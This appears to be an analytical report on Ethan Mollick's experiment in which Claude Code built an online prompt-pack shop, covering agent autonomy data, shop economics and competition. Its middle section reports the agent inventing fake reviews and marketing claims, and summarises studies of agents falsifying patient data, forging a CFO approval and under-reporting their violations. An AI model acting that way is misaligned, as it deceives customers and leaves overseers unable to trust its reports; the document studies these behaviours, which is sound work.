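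METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Mollick's request wasn't tidy, but its vagueness made it easy to satisfy.

Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In a follow-up study, METR found that models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. If the same gap held for Opus 4.5, its horizon for such tasks would be about three to seven minutes. This estimate is rough, but it is a reason to trust the build more than the customer test that followed, when Claude Code had to look at the shop through a browser.

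Faisal's account of the November update describes a similar weakness in much newer models. METR asked them to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff scored the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a score of "borderline above the bar", but METR judged none of the designs good enough to use. Faisal also cites the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real task their models could complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 41 and 33 times as long. Choosing a product that strangers will buy is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program, so a five-hour horizon for software is a poor guide to how well Opus 4.5 chose one.

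### How long Claude Code usually works alone

Anthropic can measure directly how long Claude Code works because it runs the service. Its study, published on 18 February 2026, timed what Anthropic calls turns. A turn starts when Claude Code begins work and ends when it finishes, asks the user a question or is interrupted. By this definition, Mollick's 74 minutes were a single turn, which began after he had answered the three questions.

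Mollick's turn was almost 100 times as long as the median turn, which lasted about 45 seconds. But most turns are small requests, such as a change to one file or a question about an error, so the longest turns are a better comparison. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, was just under 25 minutes in late September 2025. It had risen to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, when Mollick published his post, so a 74-minute turn was rarer than one in 1,000.

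Mollick's run was extremely long for a single request, but other people were certainly doing the same kind of thing. About 1,000 of every million turns would pass the 99.9% mark, and many users take dozens of turns in a day. Most people with runs that long were probably programmers, since Anthropic says Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for software engineering. Mollick's run was more unusual in that its user was not supposed to need any knowledge of code.

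Anthropic thinks better models only partly explain the long turns. The 99.9% figure rose smoothly from October to January, whereas Anthropic would have expected it to jump with each new release if the models' abilities were the whole explanation. It thinks experienced users had also come to trust the tool and were giving it more ambitious jobs, while the product itself improved. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions.

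The same experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Mollick neither approved steps nor stepped in during the build, and he found the shop's problems only after the agent had finished.

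Claude Code can also end a turn by asking for help, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases, Claude Code had stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. In 13% it stopped to clarify a vague request, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. Mollick's request left the kind of business open, which could have led to many such questions. Claude Code asked only three, all at the start, perhaps because he had told it that he shouldn't have to do anything.

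Turns at the 99.9th percentile became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and new users tend to give it smaller jobs. Anthropic also suspects that people worked on hobby projects over the holidays, then returned to more narrowly defined tasks at work. Mollick's shop was a hobby project too. He had no deadline and no colleagues waiting for the result, so he could let the agent keep working to see what happened.

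Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang" in its figures, meaning that models could work more independently than people let them. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while the 99.9% figure was about 42 minutes in the period Anthropic used for this comparison. Anthropic concedes that the two are not directly comparable. METR's estimate is based on how long a task would take a person, and an agent five times as fast would finish a five-hour task in an hour. The experience of Anthropic's own staff is better evidence for the overhang. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people use it for longer jobs, but Mollick's run also fits this pattern. He gave the agent far more freedom than most users did, and it managed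 to build a website.

### Nine hours and more with Claude Fable

By June, five months later, a 74-minute run no longer stood out in Mollick's own work. He described that month how he had tested Claude Fable, to which Anthropic had given him early access. One run lasted nine and a half hours, nearly eight times as long as the shop build. The jobs were different, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the models had improved.

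Mollick gives the most detail about a map of travel times. He wanted to pick a city and see, using real data, how far a traveller could get in a given time by air, rail, road or foot. He had asked many earlier models for such a map, but none had produced anything even half useful, because it requires thousands of journey times and many small decisions. Fable suggested copying the style of an 1881 map of journeys from London. Mollick agreed, and Fable worked for several hours without him.

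The record of that session shows Fable using the harness's features, which Mollick's account of the shop does not. Fable started other agents to look up travel times, and Mollick believes most of them ran on the cheaper Claude Sonnet. They collected data on more than 2,200 flights, along with train timetables and typical road speeds in different countries. Fable began writing the code while they were still searching. It then started more agents to check the code, and took notes on its progress throughout.

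The map worked, but Mollick noticed that many of the times for remote places such as Greenland were only estimates, so he told Fable to find the real ones. It set up groups of agents to do the research and test one another's results, and they found out how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island in the Pacific. This second round used what he calls "a tremendous number of tokens" in a short time. A shop that earned $1,000 a month could not afford many such rounds at the prices developers pay.

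Mollick found the experience unnerving as well as delightful. Fable had made hundreds of small choices about the map without consulting him, and he neither saw most of them nor understood the reasons for them. The full record was too long to be worth following. He compares himself to a client who approves a studio's finished work without ever visiting the studio.

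## The fake reviews: why an agent told to earn money invents claims

When Claude Code built the prompt shop, it also made choices that Mollick did not see, including inventing satisfied customers. He writes in One Useful Thing that the site was full of "very sketchy fake marketing claims" and had fake reviews. The reviews had to be fake because the shop had not opened and nobody had bought a pack. His instruction did not ask for reviews or any particular claim. He doesn't quote the site, so it is hard to tell how serious the false claims were. A few bland testimonials would be less serious than an invented endorsement from a named company.

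Claude apparently wrote the fake reviews, scrolled past them in its first customer test, and listed them as a fault only when Mollick asked for a more critical report. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since Claude could identify a fake review. It didn't use that ability while building the site, perhaps because a fake review doesn't stop a page from working.

### Four possible explanations

Mollick set no limits on advertising in his instruction. That probably contributed to the fake reviews, but it can't fully explain them, because many freelance copywriters given the same instruction would not have invented customers.

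The agent may also be imitating the web pages that language models learn from. Pages that sell downloads often have testimonials near the price, so an agent may add them just as it adds a "buy" button. The testimonials on those pages may well be genuine, but a shop with no customers has to invent them. Some human-made shops also fake their popularity. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur et al., 2019), a study of 11,000 shopping sites, describes companies that openly sold software for this purpose. One had a page about creating fake orders, titled "Fake it till you make it".

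The reviews may also have been placeholders. Web designers often fill a draft with sample text, such as praise from "Jane D., marketing manager", and replace it before launch. Mollick had said he would only run one program, so nobody was going to replace it. This could explain the reviews, but it explains a site full of false marketing claims less well. A careful designer would also leave the owner a note about the sample text, and Mollick doesn't mention one.

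The most worrying explanation is that Claude Code used fake reviews because they would help sell the packs. Mollick had defined success as income, and a new shop has no reputation. But the agent received no sales figures during the 74 minutes, so it can't have learned by trial and error that fake reviews worked. It would have had to predict this or pick up the habit in training.

A single run cannot show which of these explanations is right, because each would lead to the same finished page and several could be true at once. Further runs with different instructions could help. If Mollick had left out the $1,000 and the reviews had still appeared, imitation or placeholder text would be the better explanation. If he had added that every claim must be true and the reviews had disappeared, the lack of that limit would look like the deciding cause. The site's code alone might show that the reviews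 were placeholders, if it labels them as samples.

### What chatbots add to a shop when asked to sell more

The closest experiment to Mollick's is in *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), where 20 people used the free version of ChatGPT to make web pages for a fictional shoe shop. Each participant first asked for a product catalogue or a checkout page, then asked twice for changes that would sell more of the shop's own shoe or bring in more newsletter subscribers. Participants had to use neutral wording, such as "we need to get more people to buy our product."

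All 20 of the resulting sites had at least one deceptive design, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The designs included fake customer reviews and testimonials, countdown timers and limited-time offers. ChatGPT gave only one disclaimer in the whole study. Most participants were satisfied with their pages, and only four raised concerns when the researchers asked about the social implications.

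Some of the fake reviews may have been sample text, since the company was fictional. But heise online's *Generated online stores* provides good evidence that a commercial goal makes a large difference. It reports eight deceptive designs when the request was simply to build a shop, and 103 when the shop also had to promote its own shoe and newsletter. Sample text is unlikely to explain this increase, because it should appear as often in a first draft as in a later one. Some of the increase may come from the extra material added in two rounds of changes.

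The researchers then tried the sales requests on other models. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, produced 30 deceptive designs, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 22, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash produced five. Both GPT-4o and Claude put invented testimonials on the page. So an earlier Claude model had already made up reviews without being asked for any, as Claude Code did for Mollick.

The researchers blame the training data, which contains plenty of manipulative shops. The sales goal may well contribute here too, since a request to sell more could lead a model to imitate the pushier pages it has learned from, without calculating what a fake review is worth.

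In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) varied the goal more systematically. They had four models each write 15 parts of an online shop, such as a shopping cart or a deals banner. Each model made six versions of every part under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,080. One set gave no goal, another listed business aims such as maximising sales and revenue, and the third listed principles of good design for users. Four people with design training then looked for deceptive features.

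| Instructions | Parts with at least one deceptive design |
|---|---|
| No stated goal | 52.5% |
| Business aims | 68.3% |
| Users' interests | 46.7% |

Most of the deception appeared without any mention of sales, which favours imitation as the explanation. Adding business aims raised the rate of deception by about 16 percentage points. Most of these designs were milder than a fake review. Nearly two thirds involved presentation, such as an urgent red button or a sign-up form that didn't say how the shop would use an email address. Chen and colleagues found no invented endorsements, probably because they asked for parts of pages rather than whole pages.

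They also tested ways to reduce the problem on six of the parts, using two of the models. With no stated goal, 54.2% of these parts had a deceptive design. A plain instruction to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs lowered this to 48.6%, and a list of twelve human values, including informed consent and users' economic interests, lowered it to 38.9%. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. With the list of values, the number of deceptive parts from Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 22 to 11 out of 36, but DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed. So a general request to be honest might not have been enough to fix Mollick's shop, at least with models of that age.

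### "Moloch's Bargain"

A sales goal can also influence a model through its training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics. A model wrote two pitches for a product, and 20 simulated customers, played by another AI model, each chose the one they would buy from. One training method taught the models to write more like the winning pitches. The other also taught them to predict the customers' comments. Throughout, the models had instructions to stay true to the product description.

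El and Zou then had GPT-4o look for misrepresentation in pitches for 1,024 new products. They also had each trained model compete for customers against its untrained version, with a score of 50% meaning a tie.

| Model and training | Contests won | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
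| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

One product was a case for a Garmin watch. Before training on pitches and comments, the model didn't mention the case's material in its pitch. Afterwards, it praised the "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. Like the fake reviews, this was a specific, attractive claim with no evidence to support it.

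El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but from different training methods, and the method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more steeply than Llama's, while its sales barely changed.

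The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation rose again for both models and both training methods, by 6% to 47%. The sales gain also appeared with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%.

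Nobody was training Claude Code on the shop's sales, so this can't directly explain the fake reviews in Mollick's experiment. It is more relevant to what might happen after a launch. If an owner had an agent write dozens of sales pages and kept whichever sold best, they would be selecting for sales in much the same way, and the best-selling page might easily contain an invented detail.

### Agents with a target to meet

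Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested whether agents break rules to reach a performance target. They wrote two versions of the request for each of 40 scenarios, one that demanded the result and one that only made clear how much depended on it. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified. An agent running Minimax-M2.7 treated the other 25 as having "data entry errors" and overwrote their lab results so that they would qualify.

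The study, since updated with models from 2026, covers 12 current models. Four AI judges rated each run. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, the model Mollick used, which broke the rules in 1.3% of runs.

Mollick's fake reviews are therefore a little surprising, since they appeared in the only run he describes. The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues told their agents which ethical and legal rules to follow, whereas Mollick mentioned none. The type of task may also matter. The models falsified data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal paper, but in only 4.5% when doing a very similar job for a grant renewal. None of the scenarios involved writing advertisements, where exaggeration is normal, so a model that is careful with patients' records could still make false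 claims on a sales page.

Li and colleagues also found the same gap as in Mollick's two customer reports when they asked the models to judge their own violations. The 11 models that had broken rules recognised between 61% and 96% of their violations as unethical. Asking an agent to review its work for dishonesty before it publishes is therefore an easy and sensible precaution, although some models would miss more than a third of the problems.

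Newer models committed violations less often than their 2025 predecessors in five of nine model families and more often in four. Only two of these changes were too large to put down to chance, and both were increases. OpenAI's rate rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5, and Grok's rose from 40.0% to 62.8%. Claude's fell from 1.3% to zero, a difference of one run. Violations did become less serious in the Gemini, GLM and Minimax models.

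An experiment from November 2026 shows how much it matters where an agent finds a rule. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. The user either stated the rule in the request or left the agent to find it in a company document. In half of these runs, the software also instructed the agent to continue until the job was done and prompted it to resume if it stopped early.

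| Where the rule was | Violations without the push to finish | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In a company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents that Lee and colleagues tested had nearly always seen the rule before they broke it. Mollick's instruction put some of the same pressure on Claude Code to finish, since it left all the work to the agent. The law on fake reviews was also not in any document that Claude Code had to open. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues tested no Claude models, and results varied widely between the models they did test. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke only 1.0% of the rules in documents, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. A specific rule in Mollick's request, such as "publish no reviews from people who don't exist", would probably have helped more than the general appeals to honesty that Chen and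 colleagues tried.

An owner can't count on the agent to admit wrongdoing afterwards, either. In a sample of violations, the six models that broke the most rules admitted it in fewer than half of their reports. One of them, Muse Glimmer 30B, had to file a financial return that still needed the chief financial officer's signature. It filed the return with a false note saying he had approved it by email, then presented the approval as fact in its report. This resembles a fake testimonial, because the agent needed somebody's endorsement and made one up.

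### What the law would have said

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on 21 October 2024, more than a year before Mollick's experiment. The rule bans buying and selling fake reviews and testimonials. It also bans reviews by company insiders who don't disclose the connection, review sites that a seller controls but presents as independent, some ways of suppressing bad reviews, and trade in fake signs of social media influence, such as followers.

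A business also may not write testimonials from people who don't exist. *FTC Finalizes Rule on "Fake Reviews"*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, gives AI-generated reviews as an example, which describes the reviews on Mollick's site almost exactly. Other invented claims, such as a false number of customers, would fall under Section 5 of the FTC Act, an older and broader ban on deceptive practices.

The FTC can seek civil penalties only from businesses that knowingly break the rule. Under the FTC Act, a business counts as knowing if the circumstances fairly imply that it knew, so an owner can't escape penalties simply by claiming ignorance. Mollick would have had very little defence if he had sold the packs, because he had seen that the reviews were fake and said so in print.

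An owner who ran the file without reading the page would be a harder case. Another law firm, FBT Gibbons, notes that the rule applies whether a person or an AI wrote the review. The FTC can't fine Claude Code, so it would most likely pursue the owner, who publishes the page and keeps the money. The owner could truthfully say they never asked for reviews, but a look at the page would have shown them that the reviews were fake, since a shop that has never sold anything can't have customer reviews. Most participants in the shoe shop study also thought that people, not the AI, were responsible for the finished site.

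Anthropic seems a less likely target. It sells a general-purpose tool, not reviews, and nobody asked its model to write these. That defence is reasonable for a rare mistake, but would look weaker if Anthropic knew that its agents regularly put fake reviews on the shops they built.

The maximum penalty in 2024 was $51,744 per violation, according to FBT Gibbons. That is more than four years of income at $1,000 a month, and a page with several fake reviews might count as several violations. The FTC probably wouldn't prioritize a shop with 26 sales a month, but it was enforcing the rule at the time. Its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template*, a form letter to companies, is dated 22 December 2025, 16 days before Mollick published his post. The letter states that the rule has the full force of federal law, so a company that received it and kept its fake reviews could hardly claim it didn't know about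 the rule.

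## Would the shop have earned $1,000 a month?

At $39 a pack, Mollick's target came to 26 sales a month, which would bring in $1,014. That is less than one sale a day, but a buyer pays once and has no reason to come back, so the owner needs 26 new customers every month, or 312 a year.

### What the owner could pay for a click

The number of visitors this takes depends on the conversion rate. Later trials in which agents ran businesses with real money provide two rates, 1.7% and 4%. To make 26 sales a month, the shop needs about 1,530 visitors at 1.7%, or 650 at 4%.

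An owner without an audience can buy ads, usually paying for each click. The most they can pay per click without losing money is the price times the conversion rate, which is what the average visitor spends. This is $0.66 at the lower rate and $1.56 at the higher one. An owner who paid that much would spend all the revenue from selling 26 packs on ads.

The limits are a little lower in practice because a payment company takes a share of each sale. At 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common US rate for card payments, the owner keeps $37.57 per pack and can pay at most $0.64 or $1.50 for a click. If they also pay $20 a month for Claude Code, they need 28 sales a month to clear $1,000, even if they pay nothing for clicks.

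Search advertising costs far more than this. WordStream (2026) found an average price of $5.42 per click across more than 13,000 search campaigns that ran between April 2025 and March 2026. Facebook clicks are cheaper. Shopify gives an average of $1.09 for October 2026, and Searchlab's *Facebook Ads statistics 2026* (2026) gives a median of $0.60 for US campaigns that aim only to bring people to a website. The table shows what the owner would gain or lose on each click after card fees.

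| Type of advertisement | Price per click | Result at 1.7% | Result at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US traffic campaigns | $0.60 | +$0.04 | +$0.90 |
| Facebook, October average | $1.09 | −$0.45 | +$0.41 |
| Search, arts and entertainment (the cheapest industry) | $1.63 | −$0.99 | −$0.13 |
| Search, shopping and gifts | $4.14 | −$3.50 | −$2.64 |
| Search, average | $5.42 | −$4.78 | −$3.92 |

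Search ads would lose money at either rate. WordStream's average conversion rate is higher, at 8.18%, but it counts any action an advertiser chooses to track, including enquiries. Even if all those actions were purchases, the average click would bring in $3.19 before fees and cost $5.42. Education ads look profitable by the same calculation, since 13.14% of their clicks convert and a click costs $4.81, but many of those conversions are probably enquiries about courses. Clicks on a narrow search such as "ChatGPT prompts for accountants" might be much cheaper, but few people would search for that.

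Facebook ads could work if 4% of visitors bought a pack. At 1.7%, the four-cent profit is too thin to rely on. LocaliQ put the average click in a Facebook traffic campaign at $0.70 in 2025, which would turn that profit into a six-cent loss. People who click on the cheapest ads may also be less likely to buy.

The owner also needs enough clicks to make $1,000 a month after paying for the $20 subscription. That number is $1,020 divided by the profit per click. At a 4% conversion rate and $0.60 a click, the owner needs about 1,130 clicks, which cost $680 and produce 45 sales. At the same conversion rate but $1.09 a click, they need about 2,470 clicks, which cost $2,700 and produce 99 sales. At a 1.7% conversion rate and $0.60 a click, they would have to spend almost $16,000 a month on advertising to make the same profit.

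So 26 sales are enough only if the visitors cost almost nothing. An owner who relies on advertising needs more sales and some money to start with, and Mollick gave Claude Code no budget. The owner would also have to pay for clicks to find out the conversion rate. On Facebook, 500 clicks would cost $300 to $545. The owner could expect eight or nine sales from them at a 1.7% conversion rate and 20 at 4%, which would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart.

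### An audience of 300,000, or none

Mollick could have found visitors without buying ads. If one in 200 of his 300,000 subscribers had followed a link, the shop would have had about 1,500 visits, nearly enough for one month's sales at the lower conversion rate. To reach a full year's 312 sales, about one in 960 subscribers would have had to buy. His suspicion that he would have made the money is therefore reasonable for at least the first few months, if he was willing to promote the shop to his readers.

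One commenter on One Useful Thing praised the build but did not want readers to conclude that anybody could become a "thousand-aire" in an hour. The commenter wrote that Mollick was "in a different orbit" from the average person and could no doubt sell many things, including a library of prompts, but that search rankings and marketing were a much less certain route to an income for everyone else.

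Mollick's claim about himself could still be true despite this objection, because he had asked for a business that would make money for him, and his audience was one of his advantages. But he built that audience over more than three years of writing, without Claude Code's help. He would also have been risking his readers' trust on a product with fake reviews and prompts that nobody is known to have tested. If he had sold 26 packs this way, the sales would have been better evidence of his newsletter's appeal than of the shop's.

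A stranger who ran the same file would have had a website that nobody knew about. They could post about it on social media, which takes work, or wait for search engines to find it, which may never happen. A stranger's sales would also be a better test of whether an agent can create an income, because they would have to come from what the agent had built.

### What small sellers earn

There is little good evidence on earnings from prompt packs. VDR Independent Research's *How to monetise Claude Code* (2026) is a self-published draft, researched largely by AI agents, that promotes its own paid subscription. It gives a price range of $5 to $49 for packs of skills, plug-ins and templates, so Mollick's $39 is near the top. Its most relevant example is a person who makes about $200 a month, a fifth of Mollick's target, selling three Claude Code skills on Gumroad, a site for digital downloads. The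 draft labels this figure low-confidence.

The same draft describes people who earn far more, but most of them already had an audience. Kleo, a software company whose founders had about 480,000 LinkedIn followers between them, reported reaching $62,000 a month within three months. The developer Pieter Levels, who had about 350,000 followers when he launched an AI photo product, has said that only four of his more than 70 projects made money and grew. Sellers who fail rarely publish their income, and some sellers who publish theirs lie about it. According to the draft, fake earnings screenshots were so common that another developer started a site to verify earnings.

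The figures for subscription apps are much better, although an app is a different product. RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026) uses data from more than 115,000 apps that manage subscriptions through the company. A year after launch, a typical app took in about $72 a month. A quarter took in more than $429, and a tenth took in more than $2,574. About 17% of new apps reached $1,000 a month at some point in their first two years.

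A stranger's prompt shop would probably do worse. RevenueCat includes only apps that have subscription income and enough installs or revenue to analyse, so many complete failures are missing. An app also keeps some of its subscribers, while the prompt shop starts each month with no sales. One advantage of the pack is that a buyer pays $39 at once, while a typical app gets about $23 a year from each paying user. Even so, I think a stranger's chance of reaching $1,000 a month is well below one in five.

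### Karpf's argument

Dave Karpf sets all of this aside. He assumes that the shop would earn $1,000 in its first month and asks how long that could last. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. With one instruction, Claude Code can build a shop that earns $1,000 a month.
2. Anyone with the same tool can give the same instruction, and nothing prevents them from selling the result.
3. The first people to succeed will boast about it, so a great many others will try.
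4. Claude Code will give them much the same ideas, so their shops will be hard to tell apart.
5. The number of buyers will not grow to match.
6. Sales per shop will therefore fall until the income disappears.

Karpf sums this up as "infinite sellers and extremely finite buyers". Suppose customers buy 26,000 prompt packs a month, enough for 1,000 shops to make 26 sales each. If 10,000 equally good shops split those sales, each sells between two and three packs and takes in about $100.

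Competition would also reduce each shop's profit per sale. An extra copy of the file costs nothing, so a seller with no customers has reason to cut the price from $39 to $19, and the next seller has reason to cut it again. The shops would bid against one another for advertising too. If a click costs $0.60 and is worth $1.50 to every shop, any of them can gain by offering more, so bids would rise until the advertising company receives most of the profit.

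Customers may also make their own prompts instead of buying them. A commenter on One Useful Thing argued that people would pay $39 for the pack only while few of them knew Claude could write it. Once most people knew, the commenter said, the pack would be worth no more than a $20 subscription.

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) say in *The Customer Is the Builder* that a customer gains by building software when the full cost, including time spent checking and maintaining it and the expected cost of failures, is lower than the cost of buying. Someone who values their time at $30 an hour and needs two hours to write and test a useful set of prompts would do better to pay $39 for the pack, but only if the seller has already tested it. Otherwise the buyer pays $39 and still has to spend the two hours.

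Some organisations have started to make this choice. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much money was involved. Purchased software gained a larger share of US investment, so buying didn't collapse overall. But a prompt pack is much easier to replace than most business software.

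### Karpf's forecast and the figures for 2026

Karpf added a timetable, which began with Mollick's post in January.

| Time | Karpf's prediction |
|---|---|
| At once | A few of Mollick's less scrupulous readers launch shops |
| Month 1 | They make $1,000 per site and boast about it, and the press rushes to cover the trend |
| Month 2 | Millions of similar sites launch, and Mollick's pack stops earning $1,000 a month |
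| Month 3 | Culture writers complain that AI is making the internet worse |
| Month 4 | Anthropic and Google announce paid agents that pick out the real products from the copies |
| Month 5 onwards | The hype starts again with better models, and the damage to institutions grows |

Mobile apps offer the best available check because app stores count new products and downloads, while nobody keeps a register of prompt shops. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, cites figures that the analytics firm Sensor Tower gave the New York Times. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store doubled in the first half of 2026, but downloads rose by only 2%. Sellers (2026), in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, counts about 560,000 new apps in those six months and 600,000 in all of 2025.

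These downloads include established apps, so they do not show directly how new apps did. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study from MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, found that new apps' combined downloads in their first three months stayed flat or fell, according to Huxiu's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026), a Chinese article on the glut of apps. Huxiu says in one place that launches doubled and in another that they tripled. In either case, the average new app got at most half as many downloads as before.

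The researchers found no new big successes hidden in the flat total. The share of apps with fewer than 100 downloads or fewer than ten ratings in their first three months had risen. This strongly supports Karpf's fifth premise, at least for apps.

Mollick's timing was less accurate, as the growth had started well before his post. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) counted 557,000 new submissions in 2025, up 24% on 2024 and the first meaningful increase since 2016. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports a further 60% year-on-year rise in the first quarter of 2026 and links it to the release of Opus 4.5. The app figures show no sudden jump to millions in the second month, although websites could have multiplied faster because they don't need Apple's approval.

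Complaints about the apps came about three months later than expected. In July, *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store* (Mehrotra, 2026) described users as tired of sorting through low-effort apps. TechSpot (2026) reported that people with little or no coding experience were driving most of the boom, which fits the premise that anyone can take part. The New York Times also covered the trend that month, but it reported that the apps had few users, whereas Karpf had expected the early coverage to be about people getting rich.

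The high earnings have the least support. The Gumroad seller's $200 a month is a fifth of the $1,000 per site that Karpf granted for the first month. Karpf's prediction for month 4 is hard to judge, because a general chatbot can already compare products when a user asks.

The evidence also doesn't show that income has disappeared. The share of new subscription apps that reached $1,000 a month within two years fell from 19% to 17% between RevenueCat's last two annual reports. That is a small decline given that monthly launches grew from about 2,000 in January 2022 to more than 14,700 in January 2026. But most of this income data predates the 2026 surge, so the next report will be a better test. Apps launched in 2025 or later brought in only 3% of subscription revenue in January 2026, but the oldest of them had been on sale for only about a year.

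### Which replies to Karpf succeed

An early seller can make money before rivals arrive. Karpf concedes this when he calls the first $1,000 a novelty effect. The agent worked for only 74 minutes, so one good month would be an excellent return for the owner. But Mollick's target was a monthly income, and the head start may already be gone. Another commenter on his post claimed to know of hundreds of people selling prompt packs and similar products made with Claude in half an hour. Being early would therefore bring in a month or two of income at most.

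Other readers argued about effort. One called it a deadly trap to think that effort determines value, because buyers pay for outcomes. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a pack must be worthless because a machine made it in an hour, but not to Karpf, whose argument is about competition. A pack could save a marketing manager $500 worth of time and still sell for almost nothing if 50 other shops offered one just as good.

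The commenter who had predicted the fall to $20 responded with the old story of a plumber who charges $500 for five minutes' work because it took 25 years to learn to do it. The plumber can charge that much because the customer can't do the job and few other people can, whereas anyone can order a prompt pack from Claude.

The same commenter suggested that a product would keep its value if Claude wrote 100 prompts and Mollick sold the seven he found very useful. This is right, because a rival could copy the seven prompts but couldn't truthfully say that Mollick chose them, and a buyer who trusts him would save the time it takes to test all 100. Malo and colleagues cite the economist David Teece for the more general point that distribution and service can protect a firm even when its product is easy to imitate. But this business differs from the one Mollick asked for, because he would have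 to do the testing himself. A stranger would also have to earn a reputation first.

RevenueCat's chief executive, Jacob Eiting, expects demand to lag behind the flood of new apps for a while, with more competition and higher costs to win each customer. But he also thinks cheap development will produce apps for groups that were once too small to be worth serving, and that these apps will attract new spending. That is a reason to doubt the premise about buyers, although his company depends on app sales and he presents the prediction partly as a hope. It is still plausible for an owner who knows an unusual trade and builds something for it. It applies much less to 500 general prompts for professionals, because chatbot users can already get something close to them for free.

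The number of possible customers is growing too. Huxiu reports that the share of US consumers who pay for AI services themselves roughly doubled in a year, though only to about 3%. More chatbot users could mean more people looking for prompts, but they may need less help with newer models, as Mollick's experience with Claude Fable suggests.

One reader asked why a seller would stop at one website instead of running 100 or 1,000. If each shop made $10 a month, 100 of them would reach the target. This might work for the first person to try it, but it would speed up the process that Karpf describes, because each owner who did this would add 100 shops to the market. Each site might also need its own advertising, and the owner would have to check every sales page for invented reviews.

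Karpf disputes only the income, not Mollick's claim about a capability threshold. His forecast depends on that claim being true, because an owner can expect to earn less from a shop if agents can reliably build one from a single sentence. If Claude Code usually produced broken shops, few people could copy Mollick, and anyone who got a working one would face less competition.

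## Simulated shops and shops with human helpers

Mollick closed his shop before it could sell anything, but other people have given agents shops to run and measured how much money they made. Some of these shops are simulated, so people can run an agent through the same year several times and measure its final balance exactly. Mollick ran his experiment only once and had no final balance to measure. Other shops are real and have real customers, with people doing physical work such as carrying boxes and making coffee. In both kinds, people chose the type of business before the agent started, whereas Mollick asked Claude Code to choose it.

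Most of this work comes from Andon Labs, a small San Francisco startup that hands businesses to AI agents and studies how they manage.

### A year with a simulated vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them orders, moves the goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat by quoting unreasonable prices or delivering a worse deal than they promised. Deliveries can arrive late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

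A full year takes millions of tokens, so the agent has to keep running the business long after its early orders have left its context window. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy stock cheaply, by haggling or by finding better suppliers.

The first two results in the table come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* and were current around January 2026. The others come from the leaderboard as it stood in September. The monthly profit excludes the starting $500.

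| Model | Balance after a year | Average monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | $258 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | $415 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $585 |
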